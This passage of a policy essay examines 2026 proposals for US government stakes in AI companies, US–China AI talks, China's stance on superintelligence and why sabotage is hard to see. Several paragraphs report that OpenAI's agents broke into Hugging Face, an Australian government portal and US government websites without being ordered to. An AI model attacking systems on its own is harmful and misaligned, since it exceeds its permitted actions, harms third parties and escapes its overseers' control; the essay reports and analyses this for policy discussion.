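The most direct move toward public ownership came in June 2026, when Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that the president had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic did not take part. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was suggesting a five percent government stake in each leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large ones.

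Under these proposals, a government with five percent of a company's shares would receive a small part of the profits but could not choose the chief executive or order the company to secure its models. With half the shares, it might be able to do both. Even then, the companies would remain separate and compete with each other, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge. Much of the 2026 debate was about who should receive the profits from AI, while his case for government control is about who can keep superintelligence secure and who should command it.

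The Trump administration has shown that it can buy shares quickly. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It also cites an estimate that the government had committed about $10 billion, mostly for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS News that the administration had acquired the stakes without approval from Congress. Congress had authorised the purchases in earlier cases, such as the bank rescues of 2008.

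Of the 41 deals, the government had only announced 22, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Another 15 had closed, and four had closed in part. A Senate bill would give the Pentagon express authority until 2037 to buy shares in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI laboratories.

Semafor reported on December 1 that Trump was considering a government stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. In an interview a week earlier, he had said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. A stake might give the government some influence over who receives the best chips, but it would not create a government AGI project. The government can already restrict chip sales without owning a stake.

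Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from a "soft" kind that works through shares and profit-sharing. He thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. If officials are part-owners, he argues, they have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue, and innovation suffers. He would rather use broad taxes to share the wealth and general regulations to address the risks.

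Thierer's argument is strong against the share deals. If the aim is to give the public some of the profits, a tax does that without making the government a partner in particular companies. DeHaven similarly compares the government to a referee who has bought part of one of the teams. In AI, the conflict of interest would affect safety. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would lose money whenever it made the company delay a model. It would also have a reason to favour OpenAI over a more careful competitor.

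Thierer's answer to Aschenbrenner is weaker. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years cares less about a wide choice of products than about whether China can steal the crucial model and whether anyone can control it. A tax would not help with either problem. Regulation might, and Thierer allows for it, but the administration has mostly opposed new rules. His point about discovery matters even in an emergency, because nobody yet knows which method of controlling a superintelligence will work, and a single project could choose the wrong one. Forethought raised a similar worry about losing competing ideas.

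### How the forecast of an American project stands

Aschenbrenner expected a scare to change the government's mind, and events in 2026 came close to two of the scares he had described. One was an AI system breaking into critical systems by itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that they also got into an Australian government portal and several US government websites. The attacks caused no disaster, but they showed publicly that AI agents can attack real organisations without being ordered to.

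The other scare was the discovery of Chinese spies at the leading laboratories. In the autumn, *The New York Times* reported that American security services suspected that a businesswoman who had been involved with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that China called the accusation groundless and that Nvidia's board had no reason to believe any secrets were compromised. Huang resigned. CBS News reported that the White House was then instrumental in reinstating him.

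Neither case matches the prediction exactly, since Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models and the spying remains unproven. But the government responded mildly to both. The break-ins led to a voluntary accord and a coordinating body. After the Nvidia affair, the White House wanted the company's chief executive back in his job. Neither response resembled the sudden mobilisation of March 2020, on which Aschenbrenner models his forecast.

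The United States has not started a national AGI project, probably mainly because the government has not needed to pay for one. Companies are financing the data centres, and the president believes that control would hold them back. He told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. A national project would control it more tightly than any regulation he has rejected.

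Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a worse incident could change the politics within weeks, as he expects. Funding would be harder to get than before, because Democrats won majorities in Congress in November and would have to approve money for a project run by a president they distrust. A merger by the end of 2028 is still possible, but little that the US government has done so far suggests that one is likely.

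### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also find that, at least in public, Chinese leaders are not obviously talking or acting as if they want to reach superintelligence first.

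Official Chinese policy has mostly promoted the wide use of AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development strongly oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, issued that August, aims to have AI agents and devices in use across 70 percent of the relevant markets by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets without having the most capable model, and a government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably have set different ones.

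Xi's speeches on international AI policy are consistent with this. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, which does not fit well with pursuing a monopoly. But publishing also helps them win customers and influence, and they can stop at any time.

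Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, which he and three co-authors released in April 2026, traces how American technology companies spread the idea. A Transformer article based on that research describes newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

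This research is good evidence about where the belief came from but weaker evidence about China, because people can promote a claim for money and still be right. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier lobbies that had inside information and exaggerated foreign threats. But finding out what Beijing intends requires evidence about Beijing itself, and a secret programme would leave few public traces.

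Some Chinese companies, however, say they are aiming for AGI or beyond. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has long said that he wants to build AGI. But these are companies, not the government, and their budgets are modest by American standards. Alibaba had promised about $53 billion over three years, roughly a fourteenth of what the four biggest American spenders planned for 2026 alone. The government may also be moving toward pursuing AGI, if CNAS is right that Beijing's interest in it is growing.

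China's restraint might also reflect a shortage of chips, in which case it could end once Chinese factories catch up or Washington relaxes its export controls. American export policy has changed direction more than once. After the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips. If China isn't racing, the United States has more time than Aschenbrenner thought, but China is also less likely to make the threats that MAIM relies on. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China that it has to join one.

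### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments began talking about AI risk before the commission proposed a race. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. On November 16, three days before the commission published its report, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed in earnest in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on September 21, as part of trade negotiations. Xi visited the White House later that week. The two presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and on a regular dialogue that the Americans named the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super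 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. China soon called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on November 10 that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

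Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Rediff quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would cover far more than the nuclear agreement of 2024. But the detail comes from Bessent's television interview, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general appeal by Xi for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

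The leaders still disagree about rules. On the day Xi made his appeal, Trump told the APEC summit that he would not allow any "globalist regulation". Chips are another obstacle. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easy (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

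The two sides have described much less than Katzke and Futerman recommend. An exchange of testing methods would help both countries avoid accidents, as American advice on locking nuclear weapons did in the Cold War. But it would not show either country what the other is training in its data centres, and neither government has announced inspections or limits on automated AI research. The talks give them a place to negotiate such measures, and suggest that both leaders regard some AI risks as shared. Small steps like these can begin to ease a trust dilemma, as long as each side keeps to them.

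### Why sabotage is hard to judge from public evidence

The public messages from the Shenzhen meeting were about cooperation and human control, not sabotage. A threat of sabotage might still exist in private. Governments often deliver their most serious warnings privately, and a leader who makes a threat in public finds it harder to back down.

Acts of sabotage would be even less visible. A saboteur who planted malicious code in a rival's training system would want it to stay there. A company that found the code might not tell investors and customers, and intelligence agencies might ask it to stay silent while they investigated. Stuxnet had been operating for about a year before a security firm in Belarus found it. The public would probably not know if similar sabotage were happening in a data centre today.

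The timing and the stated reasons suggest that deterrence is not why the United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress passed over the commission's proposal when few politicians in either country took superintelligence seriously, and the administration says it prefers private enterprise. Fear of Chinese sabotage may have played some part in private, but it is not needed to explain the government's public conduct.

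The incidents of 2026 raised a problem that Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposed MAIM, did not discuss at length. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, the laboratory's engineers would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might reasonably have called it sabotage. Washington could use the incident channel to explain such an event before Beijing retaliated, but this would help only if Beijing believed the explanation. Veja reported that American and Chinese officials had not yet settled how the channel would work when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.
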